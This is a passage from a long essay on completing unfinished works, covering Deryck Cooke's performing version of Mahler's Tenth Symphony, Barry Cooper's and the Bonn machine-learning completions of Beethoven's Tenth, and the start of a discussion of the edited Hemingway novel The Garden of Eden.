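Andrews asks why Eybler and Süssmayr had such different ideas about how to finish the Requiem if closeness to Mozart were the best qualification. They scored the same movements within weeks of each other and often chose differently. In 1790 Mozart wrote Eybler a glowing reference, saying that one could only regret there were so few like him, but Eybler wrote two bars of the Lacrimosa and handed the score back.

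## Mahler's Tenth Symphony

Süssmayr had to supply whole movements of the Requiem for which no page by Mozart survives, and he passed the result off as Mozart's. Deryck Cooke, a musicologist at the BBC, had a better starting point when he took up Gustav Mahler's Tenth Symphony in 1959. Mahler had drafted it from the first bar to the last before he died in May 1911, and Cooke published a score in which readers can see what he added. The most serious objection to that score is that Mahler might have changed a good deal of the draft, since he revised his work heavily.

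### What Mahler left

Mahler usually sketched a symphony during his summer holiday, then revised and scored it over the winter. *The Compositional Evolution of Mahler's Tenth Symphony* (Whiting, 2018) dates Mahler's work on the Tenth mainly to July and August 1910. During those weeks he discovered that his wife, Alma, was having an affair with the architect Walter Gropius. The next winter he revised his Ninth Symphony instead of the Tenth, and then he fell ill.

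Mahler normally wrote a symphony in four stages: sketches, a short score with the music condensed onto a few staves (usually four in the Tenth), an orchestral draft, and a fair copy. He also kept retouching his scores after the first performances, as Dömling notes in *Zu Deryck Cookes Ausgabe der X. Symphonie Gustav Mahlers*, a review of Cooke's edition. No movement of the Tenth reached the fair copy. In *Gustav Mahler*, the composer David Matthews, who worked on the later versions of Cooke's score with his brother Colin, describes how far each movement got.

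| Movement | Bars | Furthest stage Mahler reached | What Cooke supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adagio | 275 | orchestral draft, more or less playable | tidying, some extra woodwind parts |
| 2. Scherzo | 522 | orchestral draft, very sparse in the second half | counterpoint and much of the scoring |
| 3. Purgatorio | 170 | orchestral draft for about 30 bars, then short score | part of the scoring |
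| 4. Second scherzo | about 579 | short score, with a few hints of instruments | filling-in and nearly all the scoring |
| 5. Finale | 400 | short score, with a few hints of instruments | nearly all the scoring |

More than half of these roughly 1,950 bars never reached an orchestral draft. *Mahler 10 MSS*, Cathy C's inventory on the online score library IMSLP, lists 174 pages of music, including sketches and superseded drafts. Only 72 are orchestral draft, and all but two of those belong to the first two movements. Cathy C also warns that calling a draft "complete" means that Mahler wrote continuously from beginning to end, not that he filled in all the parts.

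In some places Mahler left only a single melodic line. The writing is thinnest in the two scherzos, especially in the later part of the first. In one place, at bar 126 of the Purgatorio, he left the staves blank and wrote "da capo", an instruction to repeat the opening section. The repeat takes up 28 bars.

### Cooke's method

For a long time hardly anyone knew how much of Mahler's Tenth survived. In a 1912 lecture that Dömling quotes, Arnold Schoenberg spoke as if no more of it survived than of Beethoven's Tenth, which exists only in scattered sketches. In 1924 Alma published a facsimile of most of the manuscript and had the composer Ernst Krenek prepare the first and third movements for performance. According to the essay collection *Musica et Artes* (2014), most musicians of the time thought the remaining sketches could not be made into anything performable.

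Cooke began by transcribing the facsimile, because he was writing a booklet for the BBC's celebration of Mahler's centenary. He expected fragments, but once he had a clean copy, he found that the music ran on without a break.

He then filled out the texture where it was too thin to play. In the second movement he often had to add counterpoint, extra melodic lines played against the main one, which he made from Mahler's own themes. For the blank bars in the Purgatorio, he followed the instruction to repeat the opening and kept the same orchestration.

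The orchestration was the largest part of the job, and Cooke had little experience of it. The composer and conductor Berthold Goldschmidt helped him with the first version. From 1964 Cooke revised the scoring with the Matthews brothers. He had got to know them the year before, after Colin wrote to him pointing out mistakes. They met three or four times a year and went through about ten pages each time. Cooke had limited himself to three of each woodwind instrument, and they increased this to four, the number they inferred from the manuscript. In the agitated middle section of the Finale, where Cooke had given the tune almost continuously to the violins, they muted the strings, changed many bowed chords to plucked ones and divided the tune between strings and wind.

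Cooke and the Matthews brothers also took hints from Mahler's revisions to other works. In the draft of the first song of *Das Lied von der Erde*, Mahler had crossed out the tuba part. The second scherzo of the Tenth resembles that song, so they kept the tuba silent in the scherzo until the coda. David Matthews says they thought Mahler would have appreciated the effect. The inference is reasonable because the two pieces are closely related, but Mahler hadn't made this decision himself.

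The printed score of 1976 shows who wrote what, so nobody has to work from handwriting to find Cooke's share, as scholars did with Süssmayr's. Dömling describes the two systems it uses. Up to bar 30 of the Purgatorio, where Mahler's orchestral draft survives, Cooke's additions are in small notes. From bar 31 on, Cooke's orchestral version is in full-size notes, with Mahler's short score underneath in small ones. Cooke's tempo markings are in thin italic, and the volume includes a description of the sketches and an account of his editorial decisions. The conductor Riccardo Chailly, in *Mahler's Symphony No 10*, is glad that conductors can see the original in the score.

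### Why he called it a performing version

Cooke's full title was "a performing version of the draft for the Tenth Symphony", and he gave two reasons in his foreword for not calling it a completion. The first was that the symphony did not need completing in Süssmayr's sense, because its structure had no gaps to fill with free composition. Dömling admires the edition but leaves open whether this is quite true.

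Cooke's other reason was that nobody but Mahler could complete it. Mahler would have refined the draft in a thousand details, lengthened or cut passages, and then scored it as only he could. Duggan's survey of recordings, *The Mahler Symphonies*, quotes Cooke's conclusion that "the idea that someone else can now reconstruct the process is pure illusion".

The blank bars in the Purgatorio show how far Cooke took this. He thought it "highly unlikely" that Mahler wanted an exact repeat, and David Matthews says there is no precedent for one in the other symphonies. But no sketch for a varied repeat survives, and Cooke thought it would be presumptuous to write one. He therefore printed the exact repeat, 28 bars that he believed Mahler would have changed. This was the right choice for a report of the draft but a bad guess about the finished symphony, and Duggan finds it inconsistent.

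### The objectors

Many of the conductors most devoted to Mahler refused to conduct Cooke's score, though not all for the same reason. The Spectator reports that Bruno Walter, who had been Mahler's closest colleague, thought even the first movement should go unplayed. Dömling traces a similar report to a remark by the editor Erwin Ratz. Neither gives Walter's reasoning. The only evidence here of Pierre Boulez's view is one line, "there is no Mahler Tenth", which the music blog Ionarts quotes in *Mahler Festival Leipzig* (2011). Ionarts answers that Boulez also said Schubert was not music, but that has no bearing on the Tenth.

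According to Duggan, Leonard Bernstein objected that Mahler could never have finished the Tenth even if he had lived, because he "had said it all in the Ninth". Duggan calls this rubbish. Alma's memoirs offer a little support for Bernstein's view, since she recalled that Mahler had a kind of dread of going back to the Tenth in his last winter. But he had already drafted it to the end, so he evidently had more to say. His reluctance may have had more to do with his marriage, since he had scrawled cries of despair all over the manuscript.

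The philosopher Theodor Adorno argued against performing the draft by comparing it to a master's sketches for unfinished pictures. Someone who can imagine the finished picture, he wrote, would rather file such sketches away and look at them in private than hang them on the wall. Ionarts' *Gustav Mahler* (2011) points out that this assumes the listener has the facsimile and the considerable skill needed to hear an orchestra in it. For everyone else, following Adorno's advice means not knowing the piece. Jack Diether, an American Mahler scholar, replied that letting people hear what Mahler wrote mattered more than protecting them from what he didn't write.

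Ratz was the most powerful of them because he was chief editor of the collected edition of Mahler's works. He published the Adagio alone in 1964, in a text meant to be free of all foreign additions. *Mahler's Tenth Symphony* (2014), an essay in *Musica et Artes*, repeats a report that Ratz talked the German musicologist Hans Wollschläger into abandoning a version of his own. Mahler's biographer Henry-Louis de La Grange disputes the report.

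### The Adagio is a draft too

Mahler did not finish the Adagio, although several conductors who refuse Cooke's score are willing to play that movement because they believe it is the only one he finished. An edition that adds nothing can still be wrong, and Colin Matthews (2025) gives examples in *Tempo Relationships in the Adagio of Mahler's Tenth Symphony*. He admits that as Cooke's co-editor he will mostly take Cooke's side, though he also finds mistakes by Cooke.

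Near the end, from bar 178, the trombones play the main theme without the lower strings that double it everywhere else. The handwriting there is untidy, and Matthews thinks Mahler left the strings out because he was in a hurry. Ratz printed the passage as written, and many orchestras play it that way.

Bar 74 is more instructive because even the autograph of Mahler's most advanced draft does not have the note he had decided on. This orchestral draft has a B in the bass, while both earlier sketches have a C sharp. In the later sketch he placed the note a little ambiguously, and he apparently misread it when he copied it out. Three published editions of the Adagio and Cooke's score all reproduced the B. In 1998 the conductor Justin Brown pointed out to Matthews that the chord was the only one of its kind among the movement's accompanying chords, and that the note was ambiguous in the later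 sketch. The odd chord gave a reason to suspect an error, and the clear C sharp in the earlier sketch confirms it.

Cooke could also go wrong by relying on his taste. For a second violin part in bars 187 to 193, he chose C sharps because they "sounded better". The sketches, including a page that became available only later, make it almost certain that Mahler meant C naturals, which Ratz had printed.

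Some readings remain in dispute. Matthews considers the clashing second violin notes in bars 170 and 171 a plain copying error, in which Mahler put a cello part in the wrong clef. Dömling thinks the draft is unmistakable there and a copying error is a poor explanation. He compared samples of both editions and finds Cooke's reading better in some places and Ratz's in others. He also doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between editing and completing this movement.

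### How much Mahler would have changed

Critics who raise the revision objection accept that Cooke reported the draft honestly, but argue that the draft is not the work because Mahler changed so much between draft and print. The objection's strength depends on how much he changed in the symphonies he finished.

Mahler's Ninth is the best comparison for the Tenth, since he wrote it just before. Colin Matthews says that the orchestral draft and the fair copy of its first two movements differ in structure, enough to show how radically Mahler could rework music at a late stage. Whiting finds major revisions, and even sweeping changes of form, throughout the orchestral draft.

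Mahler altered the structure of at least two of the Ninth's four movements after he had drafted them for orchestra. At that rate, we would expect him to have restructured two or three of the Tenth's five. But one symphony is a very small sample, and "structure" could cover anything from a cut to a new plan. Counting changed bars would give a better estimate, and this has been possible since 1971, when Ratz published a facsimile of the draft of the Ninth's first three movements. The estimate may also be too low, because Mahler had not yet brought the Tenth's last two movements to the stage at which he reworked the Ninth.

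Duggan claims the opposite, that Mahler never changed a work's basic structure once he had written it out on four staves. The Ninth seems to be a counterexample, and later in the same essay Duggan himself expects that Mahler would have revised the form of the Tenth repeatedly.

Mahler's manuscript of the Tenth has few tempo directions. Colin Matthews counts 7 in the Adagio, compared with 23 in the Adagio of the Ninth. The whole manuscript of the Tenth has only 15, and the fourth movement has none. Mahler evidently left most of them for the fair copy. Conductors have therefore had to guess the tempos, and Matthews thinks they usually take the opening viola melody far too slowly.

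Mahler also made many changes to the symphony during the summer of 1910. The title page of what is now the fourth movement once read "Finale", but he crossed that out and relabelled it as a first movement. The title page of the present second movement still reads "2. Scherzo–Finale". He tried at least three other versions of the Adagio's climax before arriving at the huge dissonant chord that is now the symphony's most famous moment.

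Mahler would probably have revised some of the five movements more than others. Cooke and David Matthews both think the second was the most likely to change, and David Matthews finds its shape not entirely convincing. Whiting's study of the drafts supports them, since both scherzos (the second and fourth movements) went through many more versions than the Purgatorio or the Finale. Colin Matthews adds the Adagio, which most people consider safe from revision. He argues that Mahler composed its climax so late that he had not yet considered how it affected the rest of the movement.

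The changes Mahler would have made are harder to determine. Whiting thinks he moved the second movement into full score early because he wanted more room for counterpoint, a staple of his symphonies since the Fifth. That suggests he would have added lines. But Whiting also finds that Mahler began the Tenth with wilder harmonies than the ones he kept, and might have toned the work down further. Knowing how much an author revises is a reason for a completer to be modest, but it offers little guidance on which notes to choose.

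### Cooke's answer

Cooke never denied that Mahler would have revised the draft, but he argued, in remarks quoted by David Matthews, that the music was good enough to survive the guesswork. He said that the thematic line throughout and "something like 90 per cent of the counterpoint and ..." were Mahler's.

The 90 per cent figure is Cooke's own estimate, and it leaves out the orchestration, which he admitted was largely conjectural. It is also a share of Cooke's score, and if Mahler would have added more counterpoint, as Whiting suggests, his surviving lines would make up a smaller share of the finished symphony. The figure is good evidence that Cooke did not invent most of the score. But it measures documentary support, and the revision objection is about fidelity to a later version that Mahler never wrote.

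David Matthews worries that the more Mahlerian he and his colleagues made the score sound, the more likely audiences were to forget that it was the realisation of a draft. They thought the risk worth taking. He overstates the case when he says that the quality of the music effectively silenced the purists, since many conductors went on refusing to play the score.

### Alma Mahler's ban and her letter

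The BBC broadcast Cooke's first version on 19 December 1960, with Goldschmidt conducting. Cooke had cut the passages in the two scherzos he thought too thin, not much more than five minutes of music. Alma, then living in New York, had agreed to an illustrated talk. When she learned that it had included most of the symphony, she banned all further performances. Colin Matthews, in a 2011 booklet note extracted in Grigorian's *Mahler*, says that Walter seems to have persuaded her and that she had not heard any of the music.

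Cooke kept working. In the spring of 1963 the conductor Harold Byrns visited Alma, read her Cooke's articles, showed her the score and played her the tape. She asked to hear it again. In a letter of 8 May, printed in the Mahler Foundation's *History Symphony No. 10*, she told Cooke she had been "so moved by this performance" that she now gave him full permission for performances anywhere in the world. Dömling wonders how this hearing could have gone, since there is testimony that Alma was deaf in her last years.

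Meanwhile, more of the manuscript had been found. The 1924 facsimile lacked over forty pages of preliminary drafts, which Whiting attributes to Alma's habit of giving pages away. Colin Matthews writes that La Grange and Schoenberg's son-in-law Felix Greissle found more than 40 unpublished pages among Alma's papers before she died in December 1964. He says Cooke used some of them for the first complete performance, which Goldschmidt conducted at the Proms on 13 August 1964. The Mahler Foundation says Cooke got access to the sketches only after Alma's death. Dömling, like Matthews, says Cooke used new pages for the 1964 score, so it is more likely that he had access before she died.

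Alma's letter allowed orchestras to play the score, but it is hardly evidence of fidelity. She had lived with Mahler while he was writing the symphony and might have known something about his plans, but she didn't mention any in her letter. Her reason was that the performance moved her. She had also banned and then permitted the same broadcast within two and a half years, and the only change was that she had listened to it and heard Cooke's case. An heir can give permission without having anything to compare the completion with, whereas Arthur C. Clarke was at least comparing Frederik Pohl's ending with his own intentions when he approved it.

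### How much other completers added

At least two people had started work on completing the Tenth before Cooke. Joe Wheeler, an English civil servant and amateur composer, worked on it from the early 1950s and made four versions. Clinton Carpenter, an American, finished his version in 1949 and revised it in 1966, but it was not performed until 1983. Remo Mazzetti, another American, followed in the 1980s, and the conductor Rudolf Barshai in 2000. Yoel Gamzou conducted the first performance of his own version in Berlin in 2010.

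Duggan ranks four of the versions from most cautious to most adventurous as Wheeler, Cooke, Mazzetti and Carpenter. Wheeler added only what a performance needed. Carpenter, who called his version a completion, felt that Mahler's usual counterpoint was missing, so he wrote new melodies to go with the existing ones. He also added quotations from every Mahler symphony, reasoning that Mahler often quoted himself.

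Carpenter may well have been right that Mahler would have added counterpoint. But Mahler's habit of quoting himself doesn't justify putting a particular quotation in a particular bar. Critics have complained that the scoring is thick and the borrowings are often unsuitable. Carpenter's version shows that a completer can follow an author's habits closely and still produce what many listeners consider a different piece.

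The conductor Theodore Bloomfield compared four performing versions in *The Musical Quarterly* in 1990. *Mahler's Tenth Symphony* quotes his judgment that Wheeler stayed closest to the manuscript, put his few additions in brackets, and produced a lean sound "nearer Schönberg than Mahler". Bloomfield also found Wheeler's score full of misread notes and clefs. If Bloomfield is right, the version that follows the manuscript most closely sounds less like Mahler than one might expect.

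Mazzetti came to the opposite conclusion about the sound. He had made his own version because he was dissatisfied with Wheeler's, Cooke's and Carpenter's, but he changed his mind about Wheeler's in 1997 while helping to prepare it for performance. He wrote that he and Cooke had imitated Mahler's middle-period symphonies and Carpenter the dense Ninth, while Wheeler had let the draft's leaner textures come through and so came closest to *Das Lied von der Erde*. Mazzetti and Bloomfield were judging the same thin scoring, and they disagreed partly about which of Mahler's works to compare it with. The draft may be lean only where Mahler hadn't filled it in yet, which would weaken Mazzetti's argument.

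The differences are easy to hear at the start of the Finale, where a line rises slowly from the low register between drum strokes. Cooke gives it to a solo tuba, Mazzetti to a solo double bass and Wheeler to the whole double bass section. For the long melody that follows, Mahler wrote "flute" in the manuscript. Wheeler leaves the flute line as it is, while Mazzetti's first version adds a second melody beneath it. Mazzetti also varied the scoring of the repeat in the Purgatorio. This is probably closer to Mahler's practice than Cooke's literal repeat, though Duggan dislikes Mazzetti's variations.

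Barshai's scoring is stronger and more emphatic than Cooke's. *Musica et Artes* calls it effective but finds that it lacks the distinctive sound of Mahler's orchestra.

### What the acceptance of Cooke's version is worth

Gramophone's *Mahler Symphony No 10 (ed R Mazzetti, Jnr)*, a review of a recording of Mazzetti's first version, refers to the "near-universal acceptance" of Cooke's version in the concert hall and on disc. It also calls the Mazzetti recording the first generally available commercial one to use an edition other than Cooke's. Cooke's had been on record since the 1960s, so for about a generation most listeners had no other complete Tenth to choose.

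Their acceptance does show that the pessimists of the 1920s were wrong. The draft makes a coherent symphony in performance, and people want to hear it. Listeners also learned from it that Mahler's music did not end with the resignation that closes the Ninth, which they could not have learned from the Adagio alone.

Musicians' acceptance is much weaker evidence that Cooke's scoring is what Mahler would have written. Orchestras played and recorded the 1964 version, though David Matthews says that its last two movements "did not sound altogether like Mahler". He and his colleagues rescored them, and orchestras then took up the new version too. Musicians have also accepted mistakes about Mahler for decades. For forty years they played the middle movements of the Sixth Symphony, on Ratz's authority, in what Colin Matthews considers the wrong order, and nobody noticed the wrong note in bar 74 of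 the Tenth until 1998.

Simon Rattle is the best-known conductor of Cooke's version and has probably conducted it more often than anyone. Lebrecht (2018), in *Rattle conducts Mahler's 10th from memory*, reports him saying that Mahler wrote the symphony from beginning to end, that "we have every single bar", and that he gets angry when people say Mahler didn't complete it. This contradicts Cooke, who had written that Mahler didn't complete it. David Matthews had feared that audiences would forget this.

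## Beethoven's Tenth Symphony, completed by a scholar and by machine learning

When Beethoven died in March 1827, three years after finishing the Ninth, he left only scattered sketches for his Tenth Symphony, the longest about thirty bars. Cooke, by contrast, had a draft of Mahler's Tenth that he could follow from the first bar to the last. In 1988 the musicologist Barry Cooper made a first movement from Beethoven's sketches. In 2021 an orchestra in Bonn played two more movements, which a team of musicians and computer scientists had made with machine learning.

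### What Beethoven left

*Beethoven X* (2022), by Gotham, Song and colleagues on the Bonn team, lists 22 surviving musical sketches in archives in Bonn, Berlin and Vienna. One dates from 1812, eight from 1822, one from 1824 and twelve from 1825, and one of the 22 is an alternative version of another. Most are a single melodic line or little more.

Beethoven also left a plan in words from 1817 or 1818, about when he agreed to write two symphonies for the Philharmonic Society of London. He imagines a pious song in the old church modes, either alone or leading into a fugue, and voices that enter in the last movement or already in the slow one. Gotham and colleagues say that nobody can tell which of these ideas he meant for the Tenth, the Ninth or some other piece. He used voices in the Ninth, but he could have wanted them in the Tenth too. The plan also mentions a hymn, "Herr Gott dich loben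 wir", but gives no music for it. The team added the hymn's traditional melody to its list as a "pseudo-sketch" and made clear that Beethoven did not write it.

Even the musical sketches are hard to read. On a page from 1825 with a fast movement in C minor, several notes have a stem but no clear head, so their pitch is uncertain. Gotham and colleagues read one of them as a D, though they admit that the ink alone probably favours E flat. They prefer D because it produces a pattern of fourths that also occurs elsewhere in the sketches and in a late piano sonata. They use that pattern to argue that the symphony's themes are related. This is somewhat circular, since their expectations about Beethoven's style influenced how they read the notes.

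Beethoven suggested that he had more. Eight days before he died, he dictated a letter promising the Philharmonic Society a new symphony that "lies already sketched in my desk". The Christian Science Monitor's *Is Beethoven still Beethoven after all these years?* reports that Cooper relied on this letter as evidence for the symphony. But the society had just sent Beethoven £100, and according to the Los Angeles Times (1989), scholars have generally read the promise as a roundabout thank-you. The surviving sketches show that the promise had some basis, but "sketched" could mean anything from a few themes to a continuous draft. Souvenir hunters took pages from the sketchbooks after his death, and some are still missing.

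Beethoven also played some of the symphony at the piano, and his companion Karl Holz described hearing the first movement. In 1868 the biographer Wilhelm von Lenz wrote that Beethoven had played the complete symphony and had sketches for every part at hand, which only he could decipher. If Lenz was right, Beethoven had made many decisions that he never wrote down legibly. But he was a famous improviser and could have filled the gaps as he played, without having decided anything.

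Holz's description is more useful because it is specific enough to compare with the sketches, and Cooper said the two fit. Vela (2022) also finds in *Enigms of Tenth Symphony of Beethoven* that Cooper's movement largely agrees with Beethoven's references to the work. This agreement is weaker evidence of fidelity if Cooper used the same testimony to decide which sketches belonged to the symphony, as he probably did.

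### Cooper's first movement

Cooper, who taught at the University of Aberdeen, spent five years looking through about 8,000 pages of Beethoven's sketches. He built a movement in which a slow section in E flat major comes before and after an Allegro in C minor. None of Beethoven's other nine symphonies goes from a slow introduction in E flat to a C minor Allegro, so nobody would have guessed this plan from them.

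Beethoven seems to have sketched little of the development, the middle part of the Allegro, where a composer takes the opening themes apart and moves them through other keys. Cooper therefore developed Beethoven's themes "in the way [Beethoven] would have done", as he told The Christian Science Monitor. He said he had not needed to invent any important themes.

Cooper was fairly modest about his completion, calling it an impression of the symphony Beethoven had in mind at the time rather than of what it might have become. But unlike Cooke, he had to choose the order of many of the fragments and compose what came between them. Beethoven may have had nothing in mind for the development, in which case Cooper's description can't apply to that section.

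It is also unclear how much of the movement is Beethoven's. Cooper reportedly used about 250 bars of sketches. The critic Alan Rich, in *Beethoven 101* (So I've Heard, 1989), gives Cooper's figure as about 200 bars, or about 40 per cent of the movement. He complains that several are second versions of the same idea. The 40 per cent figure probably overstates Beethoven's share, because a bar counts as his even if he wrote only the tune.

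The Royal Liverpool Philharmonic gave the movement's first performance in London on 18 October 1988, and most critics were unimpressed. Two critics who thought the movement poor disagreed about whether it sounded like Beethoven. Andrew Porter of the *New Yorker*, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *'10th Symphony' Needs a Beethoven to Make It Work* (1989), wrote that the music "lurches" and that some of it sounded more like an imitation of Schumann. A reviewer of the New York performance, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Helping Beethoven with the Tenth*, found it all recognisably Beethoven but thin and tedious.

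Rich complained that the music vaguely recalled other Beethoven works, such as the "Pathétique" Sonata. But the theme that most resembles the "Pathétique" is in one of Beethoven's own sketches from 1822. Bauman made a similar mistake about Mozart's "Amen" sketch. Cooper thinks Beethoven was deliberately looking back to his early music. That is possible, but Beethoven might later have noticed the likeness and changed the theme.

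Wyn Morris, who conducted the first recording, praised the movement's style and said "you can't fault it", but he also said Beethoven would have taken "more steps in the dark" in the development. I think the second remark matters more, because it means Cooper's development was too typical of Beethoven to be what Beethoven would have written.

### Winter's objection

Robert Winter, a musicologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, was well placed to object because he had helped write the standard inventory of Beethoven's sketchbooks and, in the 1970s, had published an article on the question of where the sketches for the Tenth were. Winter (1991), in *Of Realizations, Completions, Restorations and Reconstructions*, complains that people who make such "realizations" rarely state their assumptions, and that the projects have become media events that threaten to blur scholarship with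 public relations. He thinks this matters to all musicologists because most of the public has no other contact with their field.

"Realization" can mean writing out what a composer had already decided, as when a keyboard player fills in chords from a bass line, or it can mean composing the piece. Cooper's score credits the music to Beethoven, "realized and completed" by Cooper. That credit is honest, but listeners can't tell from it that Cooper composed most of the development.

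Cooper's movement also depends on the sketches belonging together. In 1985 he had written that there was no longer any reasonable doubt about the symphony. The sketches' grouping gives him some support, since all twelve from 1825 are on a few consecutive leaves in Berlin, and six of the eight from 1822 are on a single pair of leaves in Bonn. But composers put unrelated ideas on the same page, as Mozart did on the leaf with the "Amen". Beethoven used one of the themes on the Bonn leaves in a minuet he wrote for another occasion. He may still have meant it for the Tenth's finale, as some scholars believe, or he may have dropped it from the symphony.

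Even if all the sketches belong to one symphony, they may come from different versions of it. Winter's article includes new transcriptions of the advanced sketches for the first movement of the Ninth, and nothing that survives for the Tenth is nearly as advanced. The Ninth is the right comparison because it shows how much work Beethoven did between his first ideas and the finished score.

Cooper (1992) replied to Winter in the same journal with *Beethoven's Tenth Symphony*, and their exchange put further sketches from 1812, 1822 and 1824 into print. These sketches make it more likely that Beethoven was serious about the symphony, but they also spread the evidence over thirteen years. His plans could easily have changed in that time, so a completer who combines ideas from different years may produce a version he never had in mind.

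### How the Bonn team used machine learning

The German telephone company Deutsche Telekom paid for a new completion to mark the 250th anniversary of Beethoven's birth. Matthias Röder, director of the Karajan Institute in Salzburg, led the team. The composer Walter Werzowa, best known for the Intel jingle, put the piece together. Mark Gotham, a specialist in computational music, transcribed the sketches with colleagues, and the computer scientist Ahmed Elgammal ran the machine learning. Robert Levin, who had completed Mozart's Requiem, advised them.

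The musicians first had to decide where each fragment belonged. They used Beethoven's finished symphonies as a template, according to *How a team of musicologists and computer scientists completed Beethoven's unfinished 10th* (Elgammal, 2021). So the machine started from human guesses about the form of the work.

The team trained its system first on composers Beethoven would have known, including Bach, Haydn and Mozart, and then on Beethoven's own sonatas, concertos, quartets and symphonies. Beethoven's nine symphonies alone are far too few to train such a system. The team also made smaller collections for particular kinds of piece, such as fugues and scherzos.

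The system continued a motif by predicting one note at a time from all the notes so far. In BBC Science Focus' *How an AI finished Beethoven's last symphony*, Elgammal compares this to an email program that suggests the next word. The continuation worked for a few notes and then became close to nonsense, because the original motif had less influence as the passage grew longer.

The team dealt with this in two ways. Experts labelled the themes in many existing pieces and marked where the composer developed them. The programmers also built a second model that compresses a chosen theme into a set of numbers and uses those numbers, along with the preceding notes, to predict each new note. The theme therefore influences the whole passage.

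Of the other models, one added harmony to a melody, much as a translation program converts a sentence from one language to another. A second filled gaps between passages or replaced a bar that the musicians disliked, and a third assigned the notes to instruments.

Gotham and colleagues describe the aim as producing more sketch-like material, so that a composer would have enough to work with. This solves a practical problem, but the new material, however much of it there is, adds no evidence of what Beethoven planned for the Tenth. It contains only what the system learned from finished works and from the motif it started with.

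### Who chose the notes

The team required the finished piece to consist entirely of generated material. But Werzowa could use that material in pieces as small as a single bar, recombine it, and ask for new versions as often as he wanted. He could also feed a continuation he liked back into the system to extend it. He told Scientific American that there were "hundreds of options" and that he looked for "that one which grabs you".

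Choosing among the system's outputs gave Werzowa a great deal of control. If he had a hundred options at each of ten points in a movement, he could make a hundred billion billion different movements without writing a note himself. Gotham and colleagues argue that the computer kept some objectivity because it was immune to later music and had no personal style. This is a fair point about what the system generated, since they limited its training to music that Beethoven wrote or could have known. It doesn't apply to the choice among the outputs, because Werzowa knew two more centuries of music. If the result sounds like Beethoven, it's hard to say whether the credit belongs to the system or to Werzowa.

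In a later book chapter, Elgammal, Röder and colleagues describe the project as an experiment in collaboration between human experts and AI. That is a better description than the popular one, that a machine finished Beethoven's symphony.

In the same year, an orchestra in Lausanne tried something closer to the popular description. The Jordan Times reports that a neural network produced its four-minute "BeethovANN Symphony 10.1" "basically without human intervention", and that the conductor did not know what it would sound like. Listeners judging that piece would at least have been judging mostly the network's output.

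### The listening tests

The Bonn team's main evidence of success was a pair of informal tests in November 2019. In the first, a pianist at the Beethoven House in Bonn performed for journalists, music scholars and Beethoven experts, playing music that the system had developed from the sketches. The team asked the audience to identify where Beethoven's phrases ended and the machine's began, and Elgammal writes that "they couldn't". A few days later, a string quartet played one of the generated scores at a news conference. Elgammal says that only people who knew the sketches intimately could tell where the machine's music began.

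Elgammal doesn't report how many people listened or what they answered. If the join could have been in any of twenty bars, guessing would find it about one time in twenty, and "they couldn't" might mean that nobody found it or that a few people did better than chance. The test also lacked a comparison, such as a clumsy completion by a student played to the same audience. If the audience had missed that join too, missing the machine's would mean little. Later experimenters did count how often people could tell a language model's answers from Dennett's own.

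The team chose what to play, which was only a couple of minutes of music performed without an orchestra. Development of the system then continued for another eighteen months, so the tests provide little evidence about the two movements that the Beethoven Orchestra Bonn played on 9 October 2021. The team's technical paper doesn't report any listening test.

In the second test, the people who found the join already knew which notes were Beethoven's, so they may have remembered the sketches rather than heard a change of style. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how good the imitation was.

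After hearing an early excerpt, Cooper said in International Business Times' *AI Puts Final Notes On Beethoven's Tenth Symphony* that it did not sound "remotely like a convincing reconstruction of what Beethoven intended", though he thought further work could improve it. He had his own rival version, and he was judging a short sample of a completion still in progress.

In *Beethoven's Ninth and AI's Tenth* (2023), the composer Anthony Brandt compares the generated third and fourth movements of the completed Tenth with Beethoven's Ninth. He acknowledges that the system is fast and prolific, but finds it less equipped to revise, take account of context or build on an unusual choice. These are serious gaps in an imitation of Beethoven, who constantly reworked his sketches. In Bonn, Werzowa did most of the revising.

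### Why an inaudible join is weak evidence

Even if the tests had been rigorous and nobody had been able to tell where Beethoven's music ended and the continuation began, they would have shown only that the next few bars were the sort of thing Beethoven might have written, not that he would have written them. If a dozen of Werzowa's hundreds of options for a passage would have fooled the audience, Beethoven would have chosen at most one of them. Gotham and colleagues more or less accept this in their subtitle, "It could be!", and they stress how many options Beethoven himself considered and dropped.

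The test can also lead listeners to reject authentic music. If listeners in 1824 who knew Beethoven's first eight symphonies had been asked where someone else had taken over in the Ninth, many would probably have pointed to the entry of the singers. A completer who wants to pass the test therefore has reason to avoid anything so surprising, and typicality bias will then make the safer version seem more authentic.

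Joins are also local, but many of the most important decisions in a symphony affect whole movements. From two minutes of piano music, listeners can judge whether one phrase follows naturally from another, but not whether the finale should have voices or whether the scherzo belongs in the symphony.

A better test would use a work that Beethoven finished. The programmers could leave the Ninth out of the training data, give the system Beethoven's early sketches for it, and compare the result with the finished symphony. This would be a sealed-answer test, in which the author's answer exists but is hidden from whoever tries to reproduce it. Gotham and colleagues expect later systems to learn from Beethoven's sketches alongside the finished works, so the necessary data may become available. However, any musician qualified to choose among the outputs already knows the Ninth, so the experimenters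 would have to use a much more obscure piece or let the system choose for itself.

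## Novels edited from the manuscripts of Hemingway and Ellison

Walter Werzowa shaped the machine-made Beethoven by choosing among hundreds of generated options. The editors of Ernest Hemingway's *The Garden of Eden* and Ralph Ellison's second novel also worked mainly by choosing, but from the author's own writing. Both men had left far more prose than one novel could hold and had not settled how it fitted together. Although the editors added almost nothing, critics accused them of publishing books that Hemingway and Ellison had not written.

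### What Tom Jenks cut from *The Garden of Eden*

Hemingway began *The Garden of Eden* in 1946 and came back to it in the late 1950s. It follows David Bourne, a young novelist, and his wife Catherine on a long honeymoon in France and Spain. Catherine crops and bleaches her hair and wants her and David to exchange sexes in bed. She brings a young woman, Marita, into the marriage, and later burns the stories David has been writing about his boyhood in Africa. In the manuscript, a second couple, the painter Nick Sheldon and his wife Barbara, try similar experiments in Paris.

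Hemingway died in 1961. Charles Scribner Jr., the head of his publishing house, and another editor there each tried to edit the manuscript. Tom Jenks, who had not worked on Hemingway before, was the third to try. According to Narrative Magazine, he took the pages home in shopping bags.

*A Novel Hemingway Word Game* (1986), a Los Angeles Times review of the book Jenks produced, cites Hemingway's biographer Carlos Baker, who put the manuscript at 48 chapters and more than 200,000 words. The published novel has 30 chapters and about 72,000 words, so Jenks kept roughly a third. Page counts for the manuscript range from 1,500 to 2,400, probably because it consists of several overlapping drafts. Engelsberg Ideas' *Posthumous publication is a wicked literary problem* mentions three drafts, which another biographer, Kenneth S. Lynn, considered irreconcilable in plot and subject.

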